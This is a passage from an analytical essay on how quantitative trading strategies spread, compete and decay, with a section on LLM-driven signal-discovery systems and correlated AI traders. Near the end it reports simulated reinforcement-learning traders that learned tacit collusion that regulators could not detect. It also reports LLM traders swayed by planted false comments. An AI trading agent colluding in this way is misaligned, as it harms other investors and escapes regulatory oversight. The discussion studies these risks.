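Suppose that a tenth of the carriers' capital loses the trait, perhaps because a firm gave the money to new teams that copied the trading method incorrectly. The copying term is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = −0.055. The share changes by (0.025 − 0.055)/1.05, or −2.9 percentage points, to about 47.1 percent. It falls even though the trait still makes money, because the loss from copying error is larger than the gain from selection.

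At a 50 percent share, the trait can lose about 4.5 percent of its carriers' capital a year before its share starts to fall. If it loses 5 percent every year, its share settles at 45 percent. If it loses 10 percent, it eventually disappears, because 10 percent growth followed by a 10 percent loss leaves less capital than it started with (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). A method that grows by only 5 percent but copies perfectly would outlast it. Biologists call a version of this "survival of the flattest", in which a type that reproduces more slowly can win if its altered offspring also do reasonably well. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

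Copying error therefore matters most when a method spreads through people. A firm may lose much of a method when it spreads it by hiring or by training new teams, but it loses little by putting more money into a program it already runs, until that program reaches capacity. Yudkowsky's doubt about heredity in corporations applies to trading methods that spread through people.

The equation also shows that growth alone can be slow to spread a method. With perfect copying and a steady 10 percent advantage, a method that starts with 1 percent of the capital takes about 48 years to reach half. A real method would take longer, because its advantage would shrink as it spread. If a method takes over the industry in five years, it is almost certainly because other firms adopted it.

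### What selection favors

The equation applies to any trait correlated with growth, including traits unrelated to predicting prices. Economists have long disagreed about whether markets favor traders whose predictions are right.

In a 1950 article, Armen Alchian argued that competition can make an industry look well run even if nobody in it knows what they are doing. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had gas stations. An observer could predict which road would still have travelers on it. Alchian also expected firms to imitate whatever seemed to have worked for others. In his account, a firm survives by making a profit, which need not be the largest possible and may come from luck.

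Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that a business that behaves as if it were maximizing its returns gains resources and expands, while one that doesn't will shrink unless somebody supplies it with outside resources. He concluded that economists could assume surviving firms behave as if they were maximizing. Hedge funds, however, normally rely on outside resources. A fund with mediocre returns can survive on new investors' money. Lenders also affect which funds survive, and in August 2007 a fund with a good signal could fail because its lender lost patience.

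Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that accurate beliefs may not be enough for a trader to survive, even without outside money. In their model, traders keep reinvesting, and capital shifts toward those who size their bets so that their capital grows fastest over the long run. Suppose prices go up in 60 percent of rounds and down in the rest, and two traders divide all their capital between bets on the two outcomes. The first knows the true odds but recklessly puts 90 percent on up. The second wrongly believes that the odds are even and puts half on each. They pay the same prices, so every up round multiplies the first trader's capital, relative to the second's, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Every down round multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After six ups and four downs, the first trader's capital has fallen by about 95 percent relative to the second's.

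If the first trader had split the money 60 to 40, they would have gained 22 percent relative to the other trader over the same ten rounds. Their knowledge was useful only when combined with sensible bet sizes.

Blume and Easley later found conditions under which Friedman is closer to right. In a 2006 article, they let traders choose how much to spend as well as what to bet on. If traders are equally patient, can bet on every possible outcome and live in an economy of limited size, those with accurate beliefs survive whatever their attitude to risk. The result can fail when some bets are unavailable. A hedge fund is far from these conditions because its investors decide how much capital it keeps, and it can't insure against all of them leaving at once.

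In two articles from 1990 and 1991, J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that traders with mistaken beliefs may earn higher returns because they take more risk than they realize. In one of their models, such traders can end up with most of the wealth.

A fund with a worse signal can outgrow a better one if it underestimates its own risk. A fund's long-run growth above the interest rate is roughly *Sσ* − *σ*²/2, where *S* is the Sharpe ratio and *σ* the yearly volatility. A careful fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a volatility of 10 percent therefore grows by about 4.5 percent a year above the interest rate. A rival with a Sharpe ratio of only 0.4 that underestimates its risk and runs at 20 percent volatility grows by about 6 percent. Overconfidence helps only up to a point, since at a volatility of 80 percent the rival's growth above the interest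 rate would be zero.

Lenders can change the outcome. If they cut off any fund that falls 20 percent below its starting capital, the overconfident rival has about a 51 percent chance of eventually being cut off, ignoring interest, compared with about 13 percent for the careful fund. The rule would remove many overconfident funds that might otherwise have outgrown everyone else.

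## Why some firms stay ahead and strategies stay varied

A few quantitative trading firms have earned far more than the rest for years, and quants still make money in very different ways. If copying were very easy, rivals would soon match any firm that found a better method, and the industry would settle on whichever method worked best.

The lasting lead of some firms and the variety of strategies need separate explanations, because firms that all know the same rule can still be unequal, and equally good firms can still use different rules.

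### The Medallion fund

Rivals have tried for decades to match Medallion, the best-known fund of Renaissance Technologies. The firm's founder, Jim Simons, refused to give specifics about how the fund made its money, according to Fortune (2024).

Medallion returned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The compound return was 63.3 percent a year, which LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* compares with 39.8 percent for perfect timing of the stock market. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) puts the return after fees at 35 to 40 percent.

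*The Greatest Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) gives the fees as 5 percent of assets and 44 percent of profits. These would reduce a 66 percent return to about 34 percent, slightly below Morningstar's range, so the fees may once have been lower. The claim about losing years is also safest for returns before fees, because a fund that gains 3 percent and charges 5 percent loses money for its investors.

Most of these numbers come from Zuckerman's history of the firm. The finance professor Bradford Cornell analyzed them in a 2019 paper that many later articles cite, so several articles with the same figure are not independent evidence for it. Results after 2018 are even harder to check. Duprey reports that returns before fees rose from 62 percent to between 75 and 80 percent after Simons stepped back in 2010. If so, the fund's advantage did not depend on its founder.

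Cornell calculated that $100 invested in the fund in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018, a figure PWL Capital (2020) repeats. At the same rate, $10 million would have become about $40 trillion, so the fund must have paid out most of its profits.

### Why nobody caught up

With thousands of hedge funds, the best record could be due to luck. A fund with no skill and an even chance of a gain each year has about a one in two billion chance of gaining 31 years in a row. But a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an 84 percent chance of a gain each year, so about 47 out of 10,000 such funds would gain in all 31 years. Medallion's 31-year run alone therefore rules out a complete lack of skill, but it doesn't prove that the fund was unique. The size of its returns is more impressive. To average 66 percent a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1, a fund would need a yearly volatility of 66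 percent, which few lenders would tolerate.

A better explanation is that Medallion combined a very large number of weak predictions. Robert Mercer, who once helped run Renaissance, said the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time (Zuckerman, quoted in Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill 2021, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*). If every trade is the same size and the trades' results are unrelated, a firm that is right with probability *p* has an expected profit after *n* trades of (2*p* − 1)√*n* standard deviations.

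| Trades a year | Expected profit in standard deviations | Chance of a losing year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | About 1 in a million |

A rival that learned enough to make a tenth of the trades, and was right just as often, would lose money about one year in 15. Real trades are partly related, as August 2007 showed, so a real firm needs more trades than the table suggests to make losing years as rare.

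High-frequency firms also rely on a small edge repeated over many trades. Virtu's chief executive said around 51 to 52 percent of its trades were profitable, according to Aquilina and colleagues. Virtu's prospectus reported one losing day in 1,238, as Baron, Brogaard and colleagues note in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017). If 51.5 percent of trades were profitable, about 11,000 unrelated trades a day would produce that record.

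Steady returns also make borrowing easier. In a comment that appears in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, Zuckerman says that ample, cheap leverage is an overlooked part of Medallion's success and that the fund got it through consistent returns. A rival with a tenth of the signals would have less steady returns, so it could borrow less, which would reduce its returns further.

Renaissance also limited Medallion's size. In *Market force, ecology and evolution*, as in the entry model, a single firm makes the most money if it stops adding capital when it has halved the strategy's return. Farmer says that, in his experience as a trader, a firm can easily misjudge the best size by a factor of two. In his model, a fund with half the ideal capital makes three-quarters of the maximum profit, while one with twice the ideal capital makes nothing. A firm unsure of the best size should therefore keep its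 fund small.

Renaissance designed its funds for outside investors to hold much more money and trade more slowly than Medallion. Institutional Investor reports that they trailed Medallion by 17 to 19 percentage points in the first months of 2020, and Cornell called their longer record "relatively mundane". These results suggest that talented staff and good computers aren't enough to match Medallion's returns. Renaissance's knowledge seems to work best on a limited amount of capital.

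Secrecy must have helped Medallion stay ahead. PWL Capital says that employees are legally bound to keep the firm's methods secret. Morningstar reports that only employees may invest in Medallion, which also gives them a strong reason to stay. Someone with $1 million in a fund that returns 40 percent a year would give up $300,000 a year by moving the money to one that returns 10 percent. But secrecy can't have been perfect, since two researchers left for Millennium. There is no public evidence that any rival has matched Medallion since, so either the two took little with them or what they knew was not enough.

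It is hardest to judge how much cheap execution adds to Medallion's returns. LeCompte says the returns are measured after trading costs, so they reflect both good predictions and cheap execution. Outsiders would need the fund's individual orders to separate the two.

These advantages probably depend on one another, so a rival could copy each one fairly well and still earn much less. Suppose a strategy's profit depends on ten things, such as clean data, execution and borrowing, and a rival does each 90 percent as well. If the shortfalls multiply, the rival earns 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the original profit.

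### Races in high-frequency trading

Firms can also remain unequal when the rule isn't secret. If S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago, the prices of funds that track the index should jump too. Anyone still offering to sell those funds at the old price will lose money to the first buyer. This is latency arbitrage, in which many firms see the same opportunity and the fastest one gets it.

Ordinary market data show who won such a race but not who tried and failed. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015 when trading shares in the 350 largest British companies, including messages about failed orders. The data contain 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

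The average stock among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races took up about 0.04 seconds of the trading day in each stock but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

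No single firm was always fastest, but six firms won 82 percent of the races and sent the first losing message in 87 percent. Some results depended on chance, because in about 4 percent of races the exchange processed the winning message first even though it had arrived slightly after a competitor's.

The London data cover too short a period to show whether the same firms stay ahead. Baron and colleagues followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, using records that identified the buyer and seller in every trade.

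| Result | Median firm | Firm at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Daily trading revenue | 6,990 kronor | 61,354 kronor |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.6 | 11.1 |

The industry's revenue was about as concentrated as if three or four firms had split it equally, and this did not change significantly over the five years. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above the average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. If luck had caused the differences, that figure would have been close to zero.

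These figures are revenues, and faster firms might have spent more to earn them. The Swedish data did not include the firms' costs, but Baron and colleagues found no sign in the public accounts of five large trading firms that higher revenue came with higher costs.

A firm's speed relative to its rivals explained its results better than its absolute speed. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, yet the industry's total revenue did not fall. The fastest firms earned more because they reached more trading opportunities, not because they earned more on each krona they traded.

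Faster firms might also have been better at other things, so Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange sold faster connections. Firms that moved ahead of their rivals in speed after these upgrades improved their trading results, which makes it more likely that speed itself caused the improvement.

In its first month of trading a stock, a firm was slower than established firms, earned about 1,900 kronor a day less in that stock, and was 1.4 percentage points more likely to leave it on any given day. Over 20 trading days, that difference alone adds up to roughly a 25 percent chance of leaving. Many of these entrants may have been existing firms trying another stock, so the figures don't measure how often new companies fail.

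*Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) found that a few firms earned most of the revenue in American stock index futures, as in the Swedish market.

Once all the firms know the rule, they compete on speed. Copying can then make them all faster without making their profits equal, because winning a race depends on being faster than the other firms.

### Why a rare strategy can pay more

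Frequency-dependent selection helps explain why strategies stay varied, because a strategy pays less as it becomes common.

Suppose firms have $10 billion to divide between a reversal strategy and a value strategy. Reversal returns 12 percent on the first dollar and value returns 8 percent. Each strategy's return falls by 1 percentage point for every $1 billion that firms put into it.

| In reversal | In value | Return on reversal | Return on value |
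|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | 2% | 8% on the first dollar |
| $9 billion | $1 billion | 3% | 7% |
| $7 billion | $3 billion | 5% | 5% |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 7% | 3% |

If *x* is the number of billions in reversal, the returns are equal when

$$12-x=8-(10-x)$$

so *x* is 7. With more than $7 billion in reversal, value pays better, and with less than $7 billion, reversal does. Either way, firms gain by moving money toward the balance point. Reversal is the better strategy on the first dollar, but it does not drive out value.

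A rare strategy survives only if it returns more than firms could earn by putting that money into a common one. If the value strategy returned only 1 percent on its first dollar, firms would do better to put all $10 billion into reversal and earn 2 percent.

The market can take a long time to reach the balance point if firms never switch strategies. Suppose $9 billion starts in reversal and $1 billion in value, and each strategy's owners reinvest their profits, except for an equal percentage that everyone withdraws to keep the total at $10 billion. The amount in value then takes about 28 years to reach $2 billion. If firms could see the returns and switch freely, it might reach that level in months. Easy copying would therefore help maintain variety in this example by letting firms move into the rarer strategy.

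This explains why strategies stay varied, but not why firms differ. Every firm could use the same mix of strategies, with 70 percent of its money in reversal and 30 percent in value.

Farmer suggests that firms specialize because research is expensive, so each firm can study only some patterns. If modeling cost nothing and data were unlimited, every rational firm would find the same best strategy, one that exploited every pattern. For example, suppose that running either strategy costs $10 million a year and a firm has $1 billion. At the balance point, it earns $40 million after costs if it runs one strategy and $30 million if it runs both. Adding the second strategy lowers expected profit, but may still be worthwhile because it spreads risk.

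### Market ecology models

Strategies can also create opportunities for one another. Farmer calculated how much strategy *j* gains or loses because strategy *i* is in the market. Apart from a constant that depends on how easily prices move, the effect is

$$G_{ij}=\sigma_i\sigma_j\big[\rho_{ij}(1)-\rho_{ij}(0)\big]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ measure how much each strategy's position varies. The term $\rho_{ij}(0)$ is the correlation between their positions at the same time, and $\rho_{ij}(1)$ is the correlation between *j*'s position now and *i*'s position one step later.

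Strategy *j* makes money by taking positions before *i* does, and loses money by taking them at the same time as *i*. If both $\sigma$ terms are 1, a same-time correlation of 0.2 and a later correlation of 0.5 give an effect on *j* of 0.5 − 0.2, or +0.3. If *j* is an exact copy of *i*, the same-time correlation is 1. If the strategy's position also has a correlation of 0.6 with its own position one step later, the effect is 0.6 − 1, or −0.4, so each copy lowers the other's profit.

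Late imitators can help rather than hurt the firm they copy, because their buying raises the value of the stock it already owns. Farmer shows that this does not make trend following more profitable when more traders use the same version of it at the same time. However, a trend follower that reacts quickly can profit from slower ones.

Two strategies can compete and harm each other, one can like a predator gain at the other's expense, or each can help the other. Farmer's formula treats these effects as fixed for each pair of strategies because it assumes a given order always moves the price by the same proportion.

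Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer drop that assumption in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*. They simulate a market with one stock, one bond and three types of trader. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders represent non-professionals who trade mostly for other reasons, though they slightly prefer a cheap stock.

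The three types earn equal returns when noise traders have about 43 percent of the capital, value investors 34 percent and trend followers 23 percent. Each then makes 2.05 percent a year, almost the same as the 2 percent from holding the stock. The table shows roughly how returns near this point change, in percentage points, when one type has an extra 1 percent of the market's capital.

| Whose return changes | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
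|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

In the simulation, value investors, trend followers and noise traders each do worse when their own strategy has more capital and better when either of the others does. These effects change with how the capital is divided. When value investors have 55 percent of it, additional trend followers reduce value investors' returns, while additional value investors still help trend followers. When trend followers have 80 percent, the strategies form a loop in which value investors profit from noise traders, trend followers profit from value investors, and noise traders profit from trend followers.

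On average, capital moves toward the balance point from most starting mixes, but individual simulation runs fluctuate, and after 200 simulated years the shares of capital are often more than 20 percent away from balance. Near balance, the strategies' true returns differ very little, so luck moves more capital than skill does. Scholl and colleagues calculate that a Sharpe ratio advantage of 0.1 would take about 400 years to detect at two standard deviations.

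When Scholl and colleagues changed the volatility that noise traders created, which affects how much luck there is in returns, the pace at which capital approached its long-run pattern changed substantially. Varying the reinvestment rate from 0.1 to 3 times profits left that pace roughly the same, so slow reinvestment was not its main cause.

The model cannot show that a real market would keep these three strategies. Its designers chose settings so that each strategy makes money for some split of capital among them, which partly built the variety in. The simulated traders also can't invent a strategy, copy one or learn from their losses, whereas a real firm that noticed a rival's success might switch strategies within a year.

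### Evidence from real markets

The simplest prediction of these models is that a strategy earns less as more capital is invested in it, which fits at least part of the decline in published signals' returns. In the table above, some strategies also benefit from others, which fits DeMiguel and colleagues' finding that competition in other factors can raise a factor's profits.

Finding out who profits from whom is harder, because researchers need to know who was on each side of a trade. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) uses such data for one American stock index future over one month. The 31 high-frequency firms made more than $29 million, mainly from traders classed as opportunistic, but also from institutions, small traders and slower market makers. This resembles a link in Farmer's food web, but one month of data can't show whether the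 opportunistic traders would do better if there were fewer high-frequency firms.

Scholl and colleagues say that only a few studies of market ecology have used real data. Researchers have used models to find a market's balance point and show that its strategies stay away from it for decades, but nobody has done either for a real market.

In the London races, even firms that competed on speed used different strategies. Four of the six leading firms traded about five times as much by taking other traders' outdated offers as by supplying offers that others took. The other two supplied more than they took. Firms outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the offers taken in races. Not every firm can use the four firms' approach, because if they all waited to take outdated offers, none would post any.

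## What AI changes in the copying of trading strategies

Large language models can now do much of the work of finding a signal. If they also let a firm reproduce a rival's research in days, strategies could spread faster and earn less. Firms that use similar models could also end up with the same positions without copying one another.

### How a language model finds a signal

*AlphaAgent* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of three programs, each of which calls a language model. The first proposes an idea about the market, for example that a stock tends to keep rising after it breaks out of a narrow price range on heavy trading. The second turns the idea into several formulas, using a fixed library of operations such as moving averages. The third tests the formulas on past data and checks whether similar signals already exist. The first program then uses the results to revise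 its idea, and the cycle repeats.

Tang and colleagues argue that a language model tends to propose well-known signals, such as momentum, that many firms already trade. Their system, AlphaAgent, therefore penalizes new formulas that resemble known ones. It represents each formula as a tree, with prices and volumes at the tips of the branches and operations where the branches meet. It finds the largest piece that the tree shares with any formula in a library of known signals, such as Kakushadze's 101 formulas. The penalty grows with the size of this shared piece.

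This rule compares how formulas are written, not which stocks a firm would buy with them. For example, a stock's five-day price change divided by its price five days ago always equals today's price divided by the price five days ago, minus one. The two formulas have quite different trees, but a firm would hold exactly the same stocks with either. The rule also can't compare a formula with rivals' secret signals, so two firms running AlphaAgent could both avoid the public formulas and arrive at the same new one.

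Tang and colleagues developed signals on data from 2015 to 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to 2024. After trading fees, AlphaAgent's portfolio beat China's CSI 500 index by 11.0 percent a year and America's S&P 500 by 8.7 percent. RD-Agent, a similar system without the originality rule, beat them by 0.8 and 1.7 percent. In China, the correlation between AlphaAgent's signals and the next day's returns stayed near 0.02 for five years, while the correlations for three older kinds of signal started between 0.02 and 0.04 and fell to about zero.

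It is unclear how much the originality rule contributed to this. When Tang and colleagues removed the rule from AlphaAgent, the share of formulas with exceptional returns fell from 29 to 16 percent, but they also removed the limits on complexity and the check that a formula matched its stated idea.

*AlphaCrafter* (Yuan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) automates the trading as well. One part of the system proposes signals, keeps those that pass a set of statistical tests, and retests them every 90 days. A second part picks signals that suit current conditions, partly by their accuracy over the last ten days, and rejects any that a language model judges too similar to those already picked. A third part tries up to three portfolio settings on past data and trades with the one that had the highest Sharpe ratio.

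AlphaCrafter's signals also had an average correlation of about 0.02 with later returns in each half-year from January 2024 to January 2026. The system kept dropping signals that had stopped working and adding new ones, so this doesn't show that any one signal lasted longer.

### Tests that the model may have read about

A language model's training text may cover the period that researchers use to test it. A model trained on text written up to 2025 has probably learned which stocks soared in 2024, so it can propose a formula that would have bought them, even if researchers hide later prices from the test program.

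Researchers can avoid the problem by starting the test after the model's training text ends. *Is All the Information in the Price?* (2025), which groups stocks by their news headlines, starts its test in January 2022 because its model's training text ends in September 2021. AlphaAgent used GPT-3.5-turbo, for which OpenAI gives the same cutoff, so most of AlphaAgent's test period should be free of the problem.

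Yuan and colleagues ran AlphaCrafter on data from January 2024 to February 2026, using models released around the end of that period. They then ran it with pretend money in live markets from March 2 to June 12, 2026, after the training cutoffs of all three models. The table gives Sharpe ratios for the versions that used Claude Opus 4.6. The last row shows an older kind of neural network, trained on market data but no news.

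| System | U.S., past data | U.S., pretend money | China, past data | China, pretend money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCrafter | 1.34 | 1.60 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| AlphaAgent | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.18 |
| RD-Agent | 1.13 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| Older neural network | 1.38 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 0.35 |

If memory had inflated the results on past data, the language-model systems should have done worse on later data. AlphaCrafter and AlphaAgent did worse in China but better in the United States. The older network did worse in both countries, so a decline isn't good evidence of memory either.

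The live test was also too short to prove much. It lasted 73 trading days in the United States, and a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.6 has an expected t-statistic of about 0.9 over that period. A simple trend-following rule from 1979 earned an annualized 18.8 percent in the same test, more than any of the language-model systems, though it had larger losses along the way.

Many other tests have more basic weaknesses. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems that researchers had tested. Those researchers reported keeping their data in time order, so that later data couldn't leak into the design, for only 50 systems, and reported trading costs for only 47.

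### What becomes cheaper to copy

A signal's formula was already easy to copy, but someone still had to read the paper, write the program and test variations. A language model can do much of this work. It cannot give a new firm server space beside the exchange, cheap credit or years of its own order records. AI therefore helps most when one established firm copies another, which was already easier than copying by a new firm.

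A firm can also copy a method of searching for signals instead of a particular signal. *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, published with its full code, that takes the 40 most promising of Kakushadze's formulas and uses market news to choose up to ten of them. The paper reports Sharpe ratios of 1.62 in the United States and 2.23 in China on data from 2025. Because the formulas are all public, any advantage has to come from choosing when to use each one. If many firms ran the same code, they might switch signals on the same day.

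In the entry model, cheaper research leads to lower returns. If AI cut each firm's yearly cost from $10 million to $1 million, the number of firms would rise from 9 to 30, and the return would fall from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. The real effect should be smaller, since much of what a firm spends goes to things AI doesn't supply.

### The claim that signals now fade sooner

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, claim that AI has shortened the half-life of a signal, the time it takes to lose half its return, from between five and seven years to about 18 months. After three years, a signal that initially returns 10 percent a year would return 6.5 percent with a half-life of 58 months, but 2.5 percent with a half-life of 18 months.

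Their formula is

$$h=\frac{\ln 2}{\theta+\delta}$$

where *h* is the half-life in months, *θ* is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and *δ* is the extra decay that AI traders cause. Meng and Chen set *θ* to 0.012, which gives the 58 months. A half-life of 18 months requires a *δ* of about 0.027.

But Meng and Chen calculated *δ* from the 18 months, so the formula only returns the number they put into it. They attribute the 18 months to signals from 2020 to 2024 and say they followed McLean and Pontiff's method, but McLean and Pontiff's data end in 2013. Meng and Chen also simulated the fund returns they present and adjusted them to match the shorter half-life.

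They also report that institutions' portfolios became 42 percent more similar between 2013 and 2024, but acknowledge that this figure, too, comes from simulated portfolios. They did count words in real filings, and found that AI-related terms had become more than 50 times as frequent. That count measures how much more firms write about AI, not whether they hold the same stocks.

Firms that find the same true signal compete for the same return even when their errors differ, and the theory does not account for this. In the model, *δ* is proportional to how closely the AI traders' errors agree, so AI would cause no extra decay if their errors were unrelated.

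Strategies that trade on news would be a good place to look for faster decay. In these strategies, a language model turns each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another program learns which embeddings tend to come before a price rise. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite Didisheim and co-authors (2026) as documenting such a strategy, and say a Sharpe ratio above 2 is consistent with published results. They warn that rivals may be training similar models on the same public news, so a fund's risk could depend on trades it can't see. But their crowding figures come from a simulation with invented data, which can't show whether real news signals now fade sooner.

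### How alike AI traders are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. The situations varied in recent price moves, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between the stock's price and its true value. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's trades that this gap explained, then compared what was left.

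The remaining trades were correlated, and more strongly between models that scored higher on general tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so switching providers may not make a firm much less like its rivals.

The correlation limits how much averaging can reduce the models' combined error. If *N* models each have a variance of *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

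$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging a thousand such models would therefore be about as good as averaging two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters did about as well as 1.4 independent ones.

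These correlations may overstate the problem. The leftover trades include sensible reactions to recent price moves and analysts' opinions, which good human traders would probably share. The link with capability is also based on only 21 pairs of models, with each model appearing in six.

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when a larger share of the traders were language models. The models' similar behavior made the price more accurate because they were all right about the stock's value.

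The result reversed when every model received eight comments a round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market of only language models, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, whereas all three models always did so with neutral comments.

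The design partly explains this result, since every trader read the same false claims and was told to act on them. People who had heard nothing else might have sold too. A quant firm is also unlikely to let a chatbot decide each trade. If it uses a language model to write formulas and tests them on real prices, a false comment is less likely to affect the trades.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds substantial differences between families of models, and finds that markets of models settle at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people. These findings don't necessarily contradict Ross and colleagues, whose models also differed in how strongly they reacted to a wrong price. Two models can trade different amounts but still make mistakes on the same occasions.

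According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a market can work well even when its traders are individually naive, but the argument for this depends on their errors being independent. If AI traders make the same errors, the market may not work well.

### When a better tool leaves its users worse off

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a group can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is better than what each member used before. They called this algorithmic monoculture. Ross and colleagues explain that the harm arises because the users now make the same mistakes.

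The argument applies to trading with a small change. Suppose ten opportunities appear each month. A firm earns $1 million from an opportunity that it alone finds, but $400,000 if a second firm also finds it, because the two compete. A firm's own researchers find a random five of the ten. An AI tool finds eight, but the same eight for every user. The table shows a firm's average monthly profit.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own researchers | Rival uses the tool |
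|---|---|---|
| Its own researchers | $3.5 million | $2.6 million |
| The tool | $5.6 million | $3.2 million |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more with the tool. So both firms adopt it, and each makes $3.2 million instead of the $3.5 million it made before. Their profits fall because the tool finds the same eight for both of them. If it were equally accurate but found a different random eight for each user, each firm would make about $4.2 million.

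The tool can leave the firms worse off without harming society. In this example, the two firms together find 7.5 opportunities on average without the tool and eight with it, so prices become slightly more accurate. The danger to everyone else is that the firms hold the same positions and may have to sell them at the same time. If the tool's fixed choice covered only six of the ten opportunities, the firms would also find fewer together than they did without it.

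### Traders that learn not to compete

AI traders might also keep returns high by competing less. In the entry model, firms could all earn more by agreeing to invest less, but the agreement would be hard to keep. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats the profitable ones. Aldridge and Krawciw report that these traders earned collusive profits without agreeing, communicating or intending to collude.

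They did so in two ways. In the first, each program trades lightly while prices stay calm, then trades heavily for a while after a price move suggests that another program has stopped holding back. This makes it unprofitable to be the first to trade heavily. In the second, a program that loses money on a large trade through bad luck may stop trying large trades, and so never learn that they are profitable on average.

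Either way, the traders trade less on what they know. Prices become less informative, and other investors find it harder to trade. Meng and Chen cite this work as a reason to expect AI to reduce returns further, but it suggests the opposite, because traders who hold back use up a signal more slowly.

Real firms may not be able to keep such profits. In the entry model, high profits attract new firms, and a newcomer that traded at full size would reduce everyone's return. Collusion would be easier to sustain if few firms could get the signal, or if the newcomers' programs also learned to hold back. It would also be hard to police, because a regulator who read every message between the firms would find no agreement.

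### Regulators' assessments

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the European Union's financial system. According to Ross and colleagues, the board's scientific advisers also warned in a December 2025 report that institutions using similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs.

A 2025 report by IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, covers generative AI and agents (AI systems that act with little human direction). Aldridge and Krawciw say IOSCO identified gaps in how firms govern AI but did not propose detailed controls. They also found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclose using AI reported a formal policy for governing it.

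Regulators could require firms to use different models. But according to Meng and Chen, the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, warned in 2024 that strict rules of this kind might backfire. Firms could become more alike if the rules left them with fewer permitted algorithms. Requiring different providers would also do little if capable models from different companies make the same mistakes, as Ross and colleagues' results suggest.

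### The case for more variety

AI might instead make strategies more varied, because a firm can now test far more ideas, but only if firms' models don't all draw from the same familiar ideas. Suppose there are a billion possible formulas and two firms each test a million of them at random. About 1,000 formulas, or 0.1 percent of each firm's list, will appear on both lists. If both firms' models instead draw their million from the same two million familiar formulas, about half of each list will overlap.

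Tang and colleagues found that the accuracy of AlphaAgent's signals became more spread out over five rounds of search, while RD-Agent's stayed in a narrow band. They take this as a sign that AlphaAgent was exploring more widely. This is weak evidence that a system can learn to look for different signals, because signals can differ in accuracy and still favor many of the same stocks.

A wider search also finds more formulas that worked only by luck, and these will seem to decay quickly even if no rival has copied them.

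Firms have a good reason to look for unusual signals, since a rare strategy can pay more. Meng and Chen doubt that this incentive will be enough. They argue that firms share most of their data, that managers feel safer using the same methods as everyone else, and that AI can copy a newly published signal in days instead of months. They give no measurements for these claims, and the last applies mainly to published signals. A firm with private data, such as records of its own orders, can use the same language model as its rivals and still find signals that they can't.

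## What the trading case suggests about organizations staffed by AI

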